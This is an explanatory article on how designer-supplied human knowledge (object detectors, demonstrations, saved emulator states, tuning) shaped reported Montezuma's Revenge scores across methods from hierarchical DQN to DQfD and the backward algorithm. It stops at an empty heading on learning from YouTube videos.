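# Human knowledge in the Montezuma's Revenge results, from hierarchical DQN to Go-Explore

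## The game, and where human knowledge can enter a method

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game for the Atari 2600 console in which the player guides an explorer through a labyrinth of rooms, collecting keys and treasure. It is one of the best-known tests in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Points in the game are so rare that programs that played many other Atari games well scored zero on this one. Later methods raised the score into the millions, but many had help from their designers, who specified where the objects were or which keys mattered, or supplied recordings of a good player. Readers cannot tell from the score alone how much of it came from that help.

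### Rooms, keys and points

The player starts in a room with several ladders, a key, a skull that kills on contact and a locked door in each upper corner. As Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) describe in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the player climbs down the ladders on the right, moves left to the key and earns 100 points for picking it up, then goes back to a door and earns another 300 for opening it. The player earns no points on the way to the key.

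The doors lead to more rooms. The first level has 24, arranged in what *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as a pyramid. The screen shows only the room the explorer is in, so a program that makes progress keeps encountering screens unlike those it has trained on, as *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key, so a player has to choose which doors to open. Some rooms contain traps that a player can pass only at the right moment. The agent in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) never got past these traps and found only the six rooms it could reach without passing them. When the explorer dies, it reappears where it entered the room.

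The level ends in a treasure room full of gems worth 1,000 points each. After a short time the game moves the player to the next level, unless a little-known bug keeps the player in the room. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, report that every level after the third is nearly identical to it, with differences in the score on the screen and the timing of hazards such as laser beams. They therefore count finishing level 3 as solving the game. After that, a higher score mostly reflects how long a player can keep repeating the same level without running out of lives.

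### Why standard methods scored zero

The agent is the program that plays the game. It receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action and gets a reward, which in an Atari game is normally the change in score. It plays inside an emulator, software that reproduces the console on an ordinary computer. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what is on the screen. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and an agent with accurate estimates can play well by choosing actions that lead to high-value situations.

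The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen. Its input is the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is one number for every action the joystick allows. Training moves the number for the action just taken towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next screen, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the value of the best action there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

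This works when rewards are frequent. In Montezuma's Revenge, r is zero on almost every step, so the target contains only the network's own earlier guesses, and training gives no evidence that a ladder is worth more than a skull. Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives only after a long, precise sequence of actions. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) note that several hundred steps can separate one reward from the next, which makes learning harder still because later rewards are discounted. A reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its value with the usual γ of 0.99, and about 74% with the 0.999 they adopted.

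Before any of that matters, the agent has to find the key at least once. DQN explores with the epsilon-greedy rule, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one. The full joystick has 18 actions, so a particular sequence of ten random actions comes up about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Many different sequences lead to the same ladder, which improves the odds, but the route to the key is much longer than ten actions, and a wrong step can end in a fall or at the skull. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) names this exploration rule as the main reason deep reinforcement learning had failed on the game.

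DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after training on 200 million frames, and more computing power barely helped. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced Gorila, a version of DQN that ran 100 copies of the game in parallel for up to six days. Gorila averaged 4.16 points, which is equivalent to picking up the first key, worth 100 points, in about one game out of 24.

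The same paper also reports a score of 84 points for Gorila, which often appears in later tables instead. The two scores differ because the games began in different places. For the 84, the testers started the agent from 100 points in a professional player's games and counted only the points it scored from there. DQN scored 50 under the same conditions, and an agent pressing buttons at random scored 25. Some of the starting points were evidently close enough to a reward for random play to reach it.

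### Where a person's knowledge can enter

Domain knowledge here means facts about Montezuma's Revenge that a person builds into a method, not settings that would apply to any game. These facts can enter a method at several points, some much easier to overlook than others.

The most basic place human knowledge can enter is perception. The emulator produces an image of 210 by 160 pixels that doesn't mark which pixels are the explorer. Ecoffet and colleagues found that only the explorer contains pixels with a red value of 228, so a program can locate it by searching for that value. Without this hint, a network has to learn from experience that the joystick moves one small patch of the image.

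A person can also decide what counts as progress. A subgoal is an intermediate target, such as reaching a ladder. An agent that reaches one gets an intrinsic reward, which comes from the method itself and not from the game's score. The agent of Kulkarni and colleagues earned this reward whenever the explorer reached an object the agent had picked as its target, such as the door. Intrinsic rewards need not carry any knowledge of the game. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train one network to copy the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is poor on unfamiliar screens, and the size of the error serves as the reward. This rewards novelty in any game, without anyone having to identify objects such as keys.

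Human judgement can also shape the reward, but it does not always help. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people compared short clips of play, and a model learned from their choices what to reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, the human comparisons failed, while comparisons that a program generated from the true game score succeeded. This was partly because people rated the agent lower for dying, which does not lower the score, and partly because learning on this game was very sensitive to labelling mistakes.

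Human knowledge can also enter through the grouping of states. The game has too many distinct situations for a method to keep track of each, so some methods treat similar ones as the same place. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* reduced each situation to twelve attributes that a person had chosen: the explorer's location, whether each of the four keys is present, the condition of each of the six doors, and the number of keys in hand. The list supplies the information that keys and doors matter for finding one's way and that the position of the skull, for example, can be left out, though it adds no new data about any single screen.

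Human knowledge can also enter through the rule for choosing what to explore next. Go-Explore, the method of Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of cells, which are groups of similar states it has reached. It repeatedly draws a cell from the archive and explores from there. In the version with domain knowledge, a cell is more likely to be drawn when a neighbouring cell is missing from the archive. A missing neighbour to the side adds 0.3 to the cell's weight in the draw, and one above or below adds 0.1. If the archive has no cell at the same spot with more keys in hand, the weight rises by 10. A person who knew that keys open doors wrote the rule about keys, and an automatic search then set the numbers.

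Demonstrations are recordings of play that a learner imitates or starts from. They convey the route, the order of the keys and the timing of the jumps without anyone having to spell them out. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) relied on one recorded game. Written instructions are even more concise. A sentence such as "fetch the key before you go to the door" would save an agent a great deal of searching, provided the method can connect the words with what is on the screen.

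The last route, and the easiest to miss, is tuning. Somebody must choose every method's settings, and choosing them by trial on Montezuma's Revenge brings in information about the game even if nobody states a fact about it. Go-Explore without domain knowledge groups screens by shrinking them to 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Ecoffet and colleagues found those numbers by trying many combinations. The same settings led to no reward on Pitfall, another Atari game with rare rewards. The Gorila team instead tuned its settings on Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, then kept them fixed for all 49 games. Whether tuning amounts to human knowledge is open to argument, since a search can pick a number without any person understanding why it works. But tuning on Montezuma's Revenge still adjusts the method to this one game, which a reader who sees "no domain knowledge" may not expect.

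### Advantages that are not knowledge of the game

Some methods had another kind of advantage, which involved the emulator and gave the agent no information about keys or ladders. State restoring returns the emulator to a saved state, so an agent can resume from a distant room without playing its way there again. Go-Explore with domain knowledge finished the first level in 58 million frames on average, and Ecoffet and colleagues estimate that it would have needed 1.5 billion if it had replayed the route to each cell instead of restoring saved states.

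Deterministic training is a related advantage. An Atari emulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, so a sequence that worked once will always work, and a method can collect such sequences without learning to handle randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that most real applications, especially in robotics, train in a simulator anyway, and that only the finished policy needs to handle randomness. They accept that some problems have no such simulator, and they propose separate benchmarks for the two cases.

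Neither advantage is enough by itself. UCT, a classical planning algorithm that searches ahead inside the emulator, gets 0 points on Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many possible situations to search. These advantages can still account for a good part of a result, so Burda and colleagues sort earlier work by whether it used expert demonstrations, special access to the emulator's state, or both. Technical access is not always easy to separate from knowledge of the game. For example, an emulator's memory contains the explorer's coordinates and the room number, but to use them, someone needs both permission to read the memory and the knowledge of which entry holds the room number and that rooms are worth tracking.

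### Test rules and human scores

Because the emulator is deterministic, an agent could in principle score well by replaying a memorised list of button presses. Researchers guard against this by adding randomness to the test, but their methods differ, which affects how comparable two scores are. Under random no-ops, each game starts with up to 30 idle steps, so the hazards are in slightly different positions when the agent takes over and a memorised sequence fails. After that opening, the game is as predictable as before. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game by having the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. Ecoffet and colleagues liken this to a person holding a button a little too long. The Gorila tests guarded against memorisation by starting the agent from points in a professional's games.

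The emulator produces 60 game frames per second. Agents usually act once every four game frames, so the same amount of training can appear as one million frames in one paper and four million in another. Limits on the length of a test game are also given in frames. The Gorila team stopped its no-op games after 18,000 frames, or five minutes, whereas the default limit in OpenAI Gym, a widely used software package for such experiments, is 400,000, or nearly two hours. In a game whose later levels repeat, a longer limit allows a higher score.

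Papers on the game compare their agents with three human scores, two of which have misleading labels. Pohlen and colleagues took the "average human" score of 4,753 from earlier publications and gave it that name because their own expert played so much better. The human scores in that earlier literature did not always come from casual players. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 4,366.7 after random no-ops and describes its reference player as a professional. A program that passes 4,753 has therefore probably beaten someone with a fair amount of practice.

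Ecoffet and colleagues give 34,900 as the expert's mean score, but in the paper they took it from, it is the score of the expert's best game. The expert, a game tester, recorded five games that several research teams then used as demonstrations. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* lists scores from 32,300 to 34,900 for these games, with a mean of 33,220. The error is about 5% and makes the human benchmark slightly harder to beat.

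The world record of 1,219,200 points comes from a public scoreboard on the Atari Compendium website as of December 2018. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) still used the figure, rounded to 1.2 million. The record is about 35 times the expert's best score. The game changes little after level 3, so much of that gap is probably due to stamina.

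## Hierarchical DQN and its hand-built object detector

In 2016, when the best DQN agent averaged about four points on Montezuma's Revenge, Kulkarni and colleagues presented an agent that scored around 400. They called it hierarchical DQN, or h-DQN, because it divides the work between two networks, one that chooses where the explorer should go and one that learns how to get there. The agent also relied on a hand-built program that picked out objects on the screen, such as the key and the ladders. The paper describes this program so briefly that it is hard to tell how much of the 400 points it accounts for.

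### Two networks and a critic

The upper network, called the meta-controller, receives the last four screens and chooses a goal, which in this game is an object for the explorer to reach. The lower network, the controller, receives the same screens plus the goal, and chooses joystick actions until the explorer reaches the object or the episode ends. A third component, the internal critic, checks whether the explorer has reached the object and gives the controller an intrinsic reward of 1 when it has and 0 at every other step. Once the explorer reaches the object, the meta-controller chooses the next goal.

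Both networks learn in the same way as DQN, but from different rewards. The controller's value function, Q1(s, a; g), estimates how much intrinsic reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s while pursuing goal g. Training moves it towards this target:

target for Q1(s, a; g) = r + γ · max Q1(s′, a′; g)

Here r is the critic's reward. The formula does not include the game's score, so the controller can learn to reach a ladder before the agent has scored any points.

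The meta-controller's value function, Q2(s, g), estimates how many game points will follow if the agent chooses goal g in situation s:

target for Q2(s, g) = F + γ · max Q2(s″, g′)

F is the total game points earned while the controller was pursuing g, s″ is the situation in which the controller stopped, and g′ is the next goal. The discount γ, set at 0.99, applies once per goal instead of once per action. If the agent goes to a ladder, then the key, then a door, the door's 300 points still count for 98% of their value when the agent chooses the ladder.

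The controller also needs its current goal as input, so Kulkarni and colleagues add a fifth image to the four screens, a mask that marks the goal's location and is blank everywhere else. A single network can then serve every goal, and learning to reach one ladder may help it reach another. The meta-controller gets no mask because it chooses the goal.

### Training and the 400 points

Training had two stages. In the first, which lasted about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller chose goals at random and only the controller learned. It practiced reaching at least some of the objects, whether or not they led to points. In the second stage, both networks trained together for about 2 million more steps, and the meta-controller gradually replaced random choices with the goals that had led to the highest scores.

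The controller explored each goal separately. According to the conference version of Kulkarni and colleagues' paper, it acted at random on a given goal until it succeeded more than 90% of the time, and then took random actions only 10% of the time. It first mastered easier goals, such as the right-hand door and the middle ladder, and later the key and the bottom ladders. Reaching a door without the key earns nothing in the game, but the critic rewarded it, so the controller could practise that part of the route in advance.

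By the end of training, the agent scored around 400 points per episode, the reward for collecting the key and opening one door. This is the maximum score in the first room, which has only one key. A plain DQN trained for comparison stayed at zero. Kulkarni and colleagues do not say how many training runs the Montezuma's Revenge curve represents or whether they randomised the start of test games. They report no points from later rooms.

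A series of screenshots shows a test run. The meta-controller first chooses the key, and the controller heads for it, hits the skull and dies, which ends the episode. On the next attempt the meta-controller chooses the bottom-right ladder, then the key, then the top-right door, and the controller reaches all three. Reaching the ladder earns no points, but it splits the long trip to the key into two shorter ones. A single run cannot show how often the agent chose this order, although the training charts show it choosing the key and the bottom ladders more and more often.

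### What the detector supplied

The preprint describes the detector in one sentence, in which Kulkarni and colleagues say they "built a custom object detector that provides plausible object candidates". The conference version calls it a "custom pipeline" and adds that the agent still had to learn which candidates were worth pursuing. Neither version explains how the detector recognised a ladder, whether a person marked any objects by hand, or how often the detector made mistakes. Both link to an animation of the agent playing, but not to source code. *h-DQN*, an independent attempt to rebuild the agent in Python, does not supply these details either, since its developer had not managed to replicate the results and had not started on Montezuma's Revenge.

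The detector supplied the list of goals. A chart in the conference version names six: the key, the top-left and top-right doors, and the middle, bottom-left and bottom-right ladders. The detector also had to supply the goals' positions, because the mask shows the controller where the goal is.

The third human contribution was the test for whether the explorer had reached its goal. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the critic computes its reward from the relative positions of the explorer and the goal, so the system had to locate the explorer as well as the objects. The controller did not receive the explorer's coordinates and had to learn from the screen which figure the joystick moves, but every intrinsic reward it learned from depended on the critic already having the explorer's position.

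This help made the search much smaller. The agent did learn the order of the goals itself, as the authors point out, but it had only six candidates to choose from. The successful run in the screenshots used a ladder, then the key, then a door. Choosing three goals at random would produce that sequence once in 216 attempts on average, provided the controller can reach each one. Without goals, the agent has to find a route of more than 200 joystick actions, with 18 options at each step.

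The list also seems to have been selective, since the chart omits a skull and a rope that are in the same room. A general object detector would probably have proposed both, so either the program's design or a person's choice kept them out. None of the six goals moves, although the key disappears once the explorer has it, so a handwritten list of six positions would have produced the same masks. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the detector could have found objects in an unfamiliar room.

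### The case for objects as a general prior

Kulkarni and colleagues treated the idea of an object as general knowledge rather than a fact about Montezuma's Revenge. They cited research in developmental psychology suggesting that newborns and people in many cultures see the world as separate things that hold together, move continuously and affect each other on contact. Toddlers use this understanding to set their own goals, such as building a tower of blocks that won't fall over. On this view, an agent that starts with the idea of an object has roughly the knowledge a child brings to any new game.

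The paper also describes how the scheme could extend to other games. In Asteroids, the agent could earn intrinsic reward when a bullet reaches an asteroid or when the ship avoids one. In Pac-Man, it could earn intrinsic reward for reaching pellets.

These examples support the general format better than the particular version used here. Someone still has to use knowledge of Asteroids to decide that bullets should reach asteroids and ships should not. In Montezuma's Revenge, someone decided that the explorer should reach objects and left the object that kills it off the list. Kulkarni and colleagues did not run a fair test of the general claim, which would have used the unchanged detector on a second Atari game.

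At the time, finding objects in images without labelled examples was an unsolved problem in computer vision. The hierarchical DQN paper listed automatic object discovery first among the capabilities still missing for playing the whole game. The others were a flexible short-term memory and the ability to abandon a goal partway through.

### Was it the hierarchy or the detector?

The comparison with plain DQN cannot show how much the two-level structure and the detector each contributed, because plain DQN had neither. Separating their effects would require two more agents. One would have a single network and receive the detector's rewards, and the other would have two levels but get its goals from another source. Kulkarni and colleagues trained neither agent on Montezuma's Revenge.

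The hierarchical DQN paper also tested the method on a far simpler task, where every state was available as a goal and nobody had to pick out useful ones. The agent starts in the second of six states in a row, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. It earns 1 if it has visited the sixth state along the way and 0.01 if it hasn't, and half its attempts to move right send it left instead. The hierarchical agent averaged about 0.13, while an ordinary learner ended up earning 0.01. The hierarchy can therefore help without hand-picked goals when there are few enough states to try them all, but Montezuma's Revenge has too many.

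A later experiment, also with supplied goals, had a much worse result. In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained h-DQN on the first room with four subgoals: the bottom of the right-hand stairs, the key, the stairs again and the door. They provided the tests for whether the explorer had reached each subgoal, and they ended the episode at the first death so that the agent could not skip the walk back by dying after it took the key.

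In this set-up, h-DQN earned no reward until Le and colleagues changed its training so that the controller began storing experience only once it had first reached a subgoal. Even then it learned slowly. When they cut its list to the first two subgoals, it still largely failed to learn the second, reaching the key.

Their own agent did much better with the same subgoals and tests of success, because a human expert also specified which subgoal should come next. The agent kept experience for training only while its choices agreed with the expert's, so its memory did not fill with useless attempts. In 100 runs of each method, it mastered the first three subgoals quickly, and the door was the hardest subgoal.

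Le and colleagues were testing h-DQN as a rival to their own method, and their set-up differed from the 2016 one, with four subgoals instead of six, so their failure to train it does not show that the original result was wrong. It does suggest that a list of objects and a test for reaching them are not always enough, and that knowing the right order can matter just as much. Providing that order takes little effort because, as they point out, a person can write it down once, along with simple tests for each subgoal, without being able to play the game.

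*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues, describes a different two-level agent. In the notes to their code, they report that a single-level agent trained on the same additional rewards could do as well on Montezuma's Revenge as the two-level one. Their rewards did not come from the h-DQN detector, so the finding applies to h-DQN only by analogy. If it does apply, most of the benefit in h-DQN came from rewarding the agent for reaching objects, and the split into two networks was mainly a convenient way to organise those rewards.

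### Finding subgoals without labels

In *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2018) kept the meta-controller and controller but replaced the hand-made list with a procedure that searches the agent's recent experience for subgoals.

The procedure looks for two kinds of subgoal. The first is anomalies, which are unusual events such as a large reward or the sudden change of screen when the explorer enters another room. The second is the centres of clusters found by K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups. Rafati and Noelle used ten groups. They repeated the search for subgoals every 100,000 steps.

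In the first room, the anomalies included the key and the doors, and the clusters corresponded to other useful places, including ladders, platforms and the rope. After removing overlaps, Rafati and Noelle had 11 subgoals. The agent trained for 2.5 million steps on reaching targets around the screen, then for about 2 million steps with all the parts learning together. By then it was regularly collecting 400 points, the same as h-DQN.

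Rafati and Noelle still used image processing at the start, when the agent needed targets to practise on but had no experience to analyse. They chose these targets with what they call a custom edge detection algorithm, reasoning that edges in a game image often belong to objects and that objects make good targets. They used the edges only for this and did not add them to the screens the networks received.

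The early targets probably mattered more than the description "unsupervised" suggests. The procedure recognises the key as an anomaly because picking it up earns points, so the explorer has to pick it up at least once first. Rafati and Noelle report that the agent found all the rewarding subgoals during the first stage, while it was practising on targets from the edge detector. Those targets must have brought the explorer to the key and the door before the discovery procedure could label either. The paper does not report a run with random points on the screen as targets, which would have shown how much the edges mattered.

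Rafati and Noelle's agent may also have had help locating the explorer. It earned reward for moving the explorer to a chosen point, so it needed some way to tell where the explorer was, but they do not explain how it did this. If it used a hand-written rule, one part of the original detector remained.

Even so, their agent received much less information about the game than h-DQN did. The assumption that edges indicate objects applies to many games, and nobody told the agent which edges belonged to a ladder. Its score of 400 suggests that an agent can solve the first room without a list of named objects, as long as it has reasonable places to practise reaching.

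### Learning the goals from scratch

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) went further and defined goals without reference to places on the screen. Its agent, also known as FuN, builds on feudal reinforcement learning, a 1993 framework in which managers set subgoals for workers, who learn to achieve them (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025).

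FuN has one Manager and one Worker, both neural networks. The Manager turns the screen into a list of numbers, its internal state s, and learns for itself what those numbers should represent. Its goal g is a direction in which it wants that state to change over the next ten steps. The Worker chooses the joystick actions and earns an intrinsic reward for moving the state that way:

intrinsic reward at step t = (1/c) · Σ cos(s_t − s_(t−i), g_(t−i)), for i from 1 to c

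Here c is 10, and cos measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. The reward is high when recent changes in the state match the recent goals. The Worker also receives the game's own reward, and a weight chosen for each run balances the two.

The Manager learns only from the game's reward. When a stretch of play turns out better than predicted, training shifts the Manager's goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved, or away from that direction if play turns out worse. This doesn't require a person to name objects or locate the explorer.

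Vezhnevets and colleagues examined what the Manager had learned in the first room by finding the later screen that best matched its goal at each moment of play. Some screens came up repeatedly, and two of them showed the explorer at roughly the ladder and key positions that Kulkarni and colleagues had supplied, so the agent had learned part of what the detector provided.

FuN also got further in the game, solving the first room, visiting several others and scoring up to 2,600 points. However, the training curves average the best five of 100 runs, each with randomly chosen settings, so a typical run probably scored less. Vezhnevets and colleagues credit a major advance on the game to an agent published the year before, which used a novelty bonus.

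Their comparison agent is even more useful for judging h-DQN. It was a single-level agent with no subgoals, built around an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier screens. It also reached 400 points, though only after a wider search for good settings on this game. An agent can therefore solve the first room without being given any objects, and the detector's clearest benefit is in training time.

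| Agent | Source of its subgoals | Training needed for about 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| h-DQN, by Kulkarni and colleagues | Six objects from a hand-built detector | About 4.3 million steps |
| Agent of Rafati and Noelle | Edges at first, then anomalies and clusters | About 4.5 million steps |
| FuN, by Vezhnevets and colleagues | Learned by the Manager | Under 200 million steps |
| LSTM agent of Vezhnevets and colleagues | None | Over 300 million steps |

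The LSTM agent needed at least 70 times as much training as h-DQN, but the detector does not explain the whole difference. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained both of their agents with A3C, which discards each piece of experience after learning from it. DQN stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it often needs fewer steps. The original DQN is a closer comparison in that respect, and it still scored zero after about 50 million steps, more than ten times h-DQN's training.

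FuN's design also plausibly explains its slower start. Its Manager learns from game points, so it has little basis for choosing a direction until the explorer first reaches the key. The controllers in h-DQN and in Rafati and Noelle's agent were rewarded from the beginning for reaching nearby targets. Those two agents needed almost the same amount of training, although h-DQN had a list of ladders, doors and a key, while Rafati and Noelle's agent started with edges in the image. The saving in training seems to have come mostly from having targets to practise reaching, and much less from information about what those targets were.

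## Learning from recorded human play and YouTube videos

The object list in h-DQN gave the agent places to practise reaching, but it still had to discover what order to visit them in and which joystick actions would reach them. A recording of human play supplies both. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published three ways to use such recordings. DQfD stores the human's moves in the agent's memory, the backward algorithm starts the agent partway through a recorded game, and a method based on YouTube videos rewards the agent for passing the same places as the player in the video. The best scores rose from under 5,000 points to over 70,000 in less than two years.

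### DQfD: human moves in the agent's memory

DQN's replay memory stores past experience as transitions, each consisting of a screen, an action, the reward that followed and the next screen. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) put a human expert's transitions into this memory before the agent started playing. For Montezuma's Revenge, they had 17,949 transitions from five games, in which the expert scored between 32,300 and 34,900. If each transition covered four game frames, as the agent's own did, that is about 20 minutes of play.

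The agent, called DQfD, first trained on these transitions alone for 750,000 updates. The ordinary DQN target works badly at this stage, because the recording shows only one action for each screen. The network's estimates for the other 17 have no data behind them, and some will be too high by chance. Since the target takes the highest estimate for the next screen, training would spread these baseless values through the whole network. Hester and colleagues therefore added a second term, which training tries to bring down to zero:

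margin loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the human took in situation s, and l(a) is a margin, 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the network assigns a value of 2.0 to the human's jump and 1.5 to the best alternative. With the margin, the alternative counts as 2.3, so the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero only when the value of every alternative is at least 0.8 below that of the jump. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will then copy the human.

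The agent also trained on the ordinary target and on one that adds up the actual rewards over ten steps before relying on an estimate. The ten-step target spreads the value of a key back along the recorded route more quickly. The agent then started playing and adding its own transitions to the memory. The human transitions stayed there permanently, and the algorithm gave them a bonus so that it sampled them more often. On Montezuma's Revenge, their share of the training grew over time. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the agent reaching new screens, where the recordings became useful again.

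DQfD averaged 4,638 points in one of the paper's tables and 4,740 in another, although both tables report the same measure, the best stretch of three million steps, averaged over four runs. The same algorithm without the recordings averaged 0.1. A network that only learned to predict the human's actions, and never played during training, averaged 576, less than 2% of the human's score. Such a network is trained only on screens that a good player reaches, so one mistimed jump can take it to a situation that isn't in the recordings.

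The human had already solved the hardest part of exploration, finding out that rewards exist and how to reach them. The agent still had to learn to repeat the route and recover from its own mistakes. It only partly succeeded, scoring about 14% of the expert's average. DQfD beat its best demonstration in 14 of the 42 Atari games that Hester and colleagues tested, but not in Montezuma's Revenge.

How DQfD used the recordings also mattered. When Hester and colleagues removed either the margin loss or the ten-step target, the agent did worse on Montezuma's Revenge. They gave the same recordings to three earlier methods, two of which only mixed human transitions into the replay memory. All three did worse than DQfD, particularly on this game.

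### Ape-X DQfD: the same recordings and six times the score

Pohlen and colleagues used the expert's games again in an agent called Ape-X DQfD, which averaged 29,384 points. The agent played 128 copies of the game in parallel, each with a different amount of random exploration, and stored its experience in a shared memory. A separate memory held the human transitions, and a quarter of each training batch came from it. The agent did not first train on the recordings alone.

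Most of the other changes concerned rewards. The high discount factor of 0.999 made training unstable, so Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for updates that changed the network's estimate for the next screen. Without it, training often collapsed. They also compressed the values the network had to learn, using this function:

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01 · z

A value of 100 points becomes about 10 and a value of 10,000 becomes about 199, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to about twentyfold. Large rewards no longer dominate training, but the agent can still distinguish the reward for a gem from the reward for a key. Earlier agents had usually cut every reward to 1, which removed that distinction.

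Pohlen and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on six games, including Montezuma's Revenge. Scores on the games with sparse rewards fell severely without the recordings. Removing only the imitation loss, the term that favours the human's action, made no significant difference. They think this is because they applied it to only one recorded game, the expert's best, whereas DQfD applied it to all five.

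This result helps separate the human's choice of action at each moment from the recorded experience of collecting a key or opening a door and earning points. That experience was nearly enough for Ape-X DQfD. The agent could learn from the stored rewards that a distant room was worth reaching, even when nothing in its training pushed it to copy the expert's actions.

Ape-X DQfD still averaged only 84% of the expert's best score. A larger version of the network did slightly worse, with 27,927. In its best game, the agent matched the expert's 34,900 and got there faster, so it had found some shortcuts but no substantial new source of points.

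### The backward algorithm

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen started the agent near the end of a recorded human game and trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than imitation, until it could score as many points from there as the human had. They then moved the starting point slightly earlier and repeated the process until the agent was playing from the beginning. Other researchers call this the backward algorithm.

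In the recording, the explorer goes down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over the skull and up a third ladder to the first key, which is worth 100 points. Suppose random play gets through each of these five stages one time in ten. An agent that starts at the top would then reach the key by chance once in 100,000 (10⁵) attempts.

The backward algorithm first starts the agent at the foot of the third ladder, where one attempt in ten succeeds, so the agent soon reaches the reward and learns to climb the ladder. Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back once at least 20% of games did as well as the recording. The agent then starts in front of the skull. It has a one in ten chance of getting past the skull and at least a one in five chance of finishing from there, so on average at least one attempt in 50 succeeds.

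| Start of each attempt | Stage to learn | Chance of the key after the backward training so far | Chance of the key with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot of the third ladder | Climb to the key | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| In front of the skull | Jump over it | At least 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Top of the second ladder | Climb down | At least 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top of the rope | Climb down | At least 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
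| Normal start of the game | Climb down the first ladder | At least 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |

The odds stop getting worse because the 20% rule applies again at every new start. On these figures, the agent would need about 210 attempts in total to succeed once from each of the five starting points. Learning each stage properly takes more attempts, but the number grows in proportion to the length of the route, whereas with random play it multiplies by ten with every stage.

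Salimans and Chen checked the principle on a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions at each of N positions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Learning takes on the order of 2^N steps if every attempt starts at the first position, but on the order of N² if the starting point moves backwards through a demonstration. For 20 positions, that is about a million steps compared with 400. Their measurements matched both growth rates.

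The real game is harder than the example, partly because the agent rarely arrives at the exact state from which it practised the next stage. Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration at a different frame rate from the one the agent used, and the agent's actions were slightly random, so it had to handle situations that were only similar to the recorded ones. They moved the start by short stretches of time instead of whole stages, and spread the 1,024 parallel games over a small range of starting points for variety. Before each game, the algorithm fed the network the moments leading up to the start so its memory of recent screens was not empty.

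#### Results and the need for saved states

The demonstration scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes of play. Salimans and Chen were novices at the game, but they made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, so it was better than anything they could have played straight through.

Their agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play, 4% more than the demonstration. It mostly followed the recorded route but picked up more gems on the way. It also took a key that reappears after enough time, a feature of the game its trainers had not known about, and then continued differently from the demonstration. Because training rewarded points rather than resemblance to the human, the agent could keep such improvements.

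This result took two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, at least 26 years of play at normal speed. That much computation ruled out repeated runs, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how reliably the method worked. They also had to tune the randomness of the agent's actions carefully, because too much made it fail somewhere in a long game and too little stopped it from discovering anything. They could not find settings that worked for the full length of Pitfall or Gravitar, another Atari game.

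The agent's score also depended on how it was tested. Random no-ops hardly affected it, and it still reached the demonstration's score in most games. With sticky actions at a 25% repeat rate, its average fell to 10,000, well below the demonstration's score. Salimans and Chen observed informally that people also do worse under these conditions, though their scores drop less. Ecoffet and colleagues later used the backward algorithm on action sequences found by Go-Explore, and only 40% of their attempts with a single sequence succeeded.

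The algorithm must restore a saved emulator state for every starting point, whereas DQfD needs no saved states. Earlier researchers had started agents from saved points in human games, but without moving the starting point gradually backwards. Salimans and Chen found this gradual movement vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried moving the starting point on a fixed schedule, but on Montezuma's Revenge it was crucial to wait until the agent was ready.

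The human contribution to exploration was larger than in DQfD. The human player had already found the rewards, and restoring game states from the recording also put the agent close to them. The agent still had to make many searches, but each was short.

### Learning from YouTube videos

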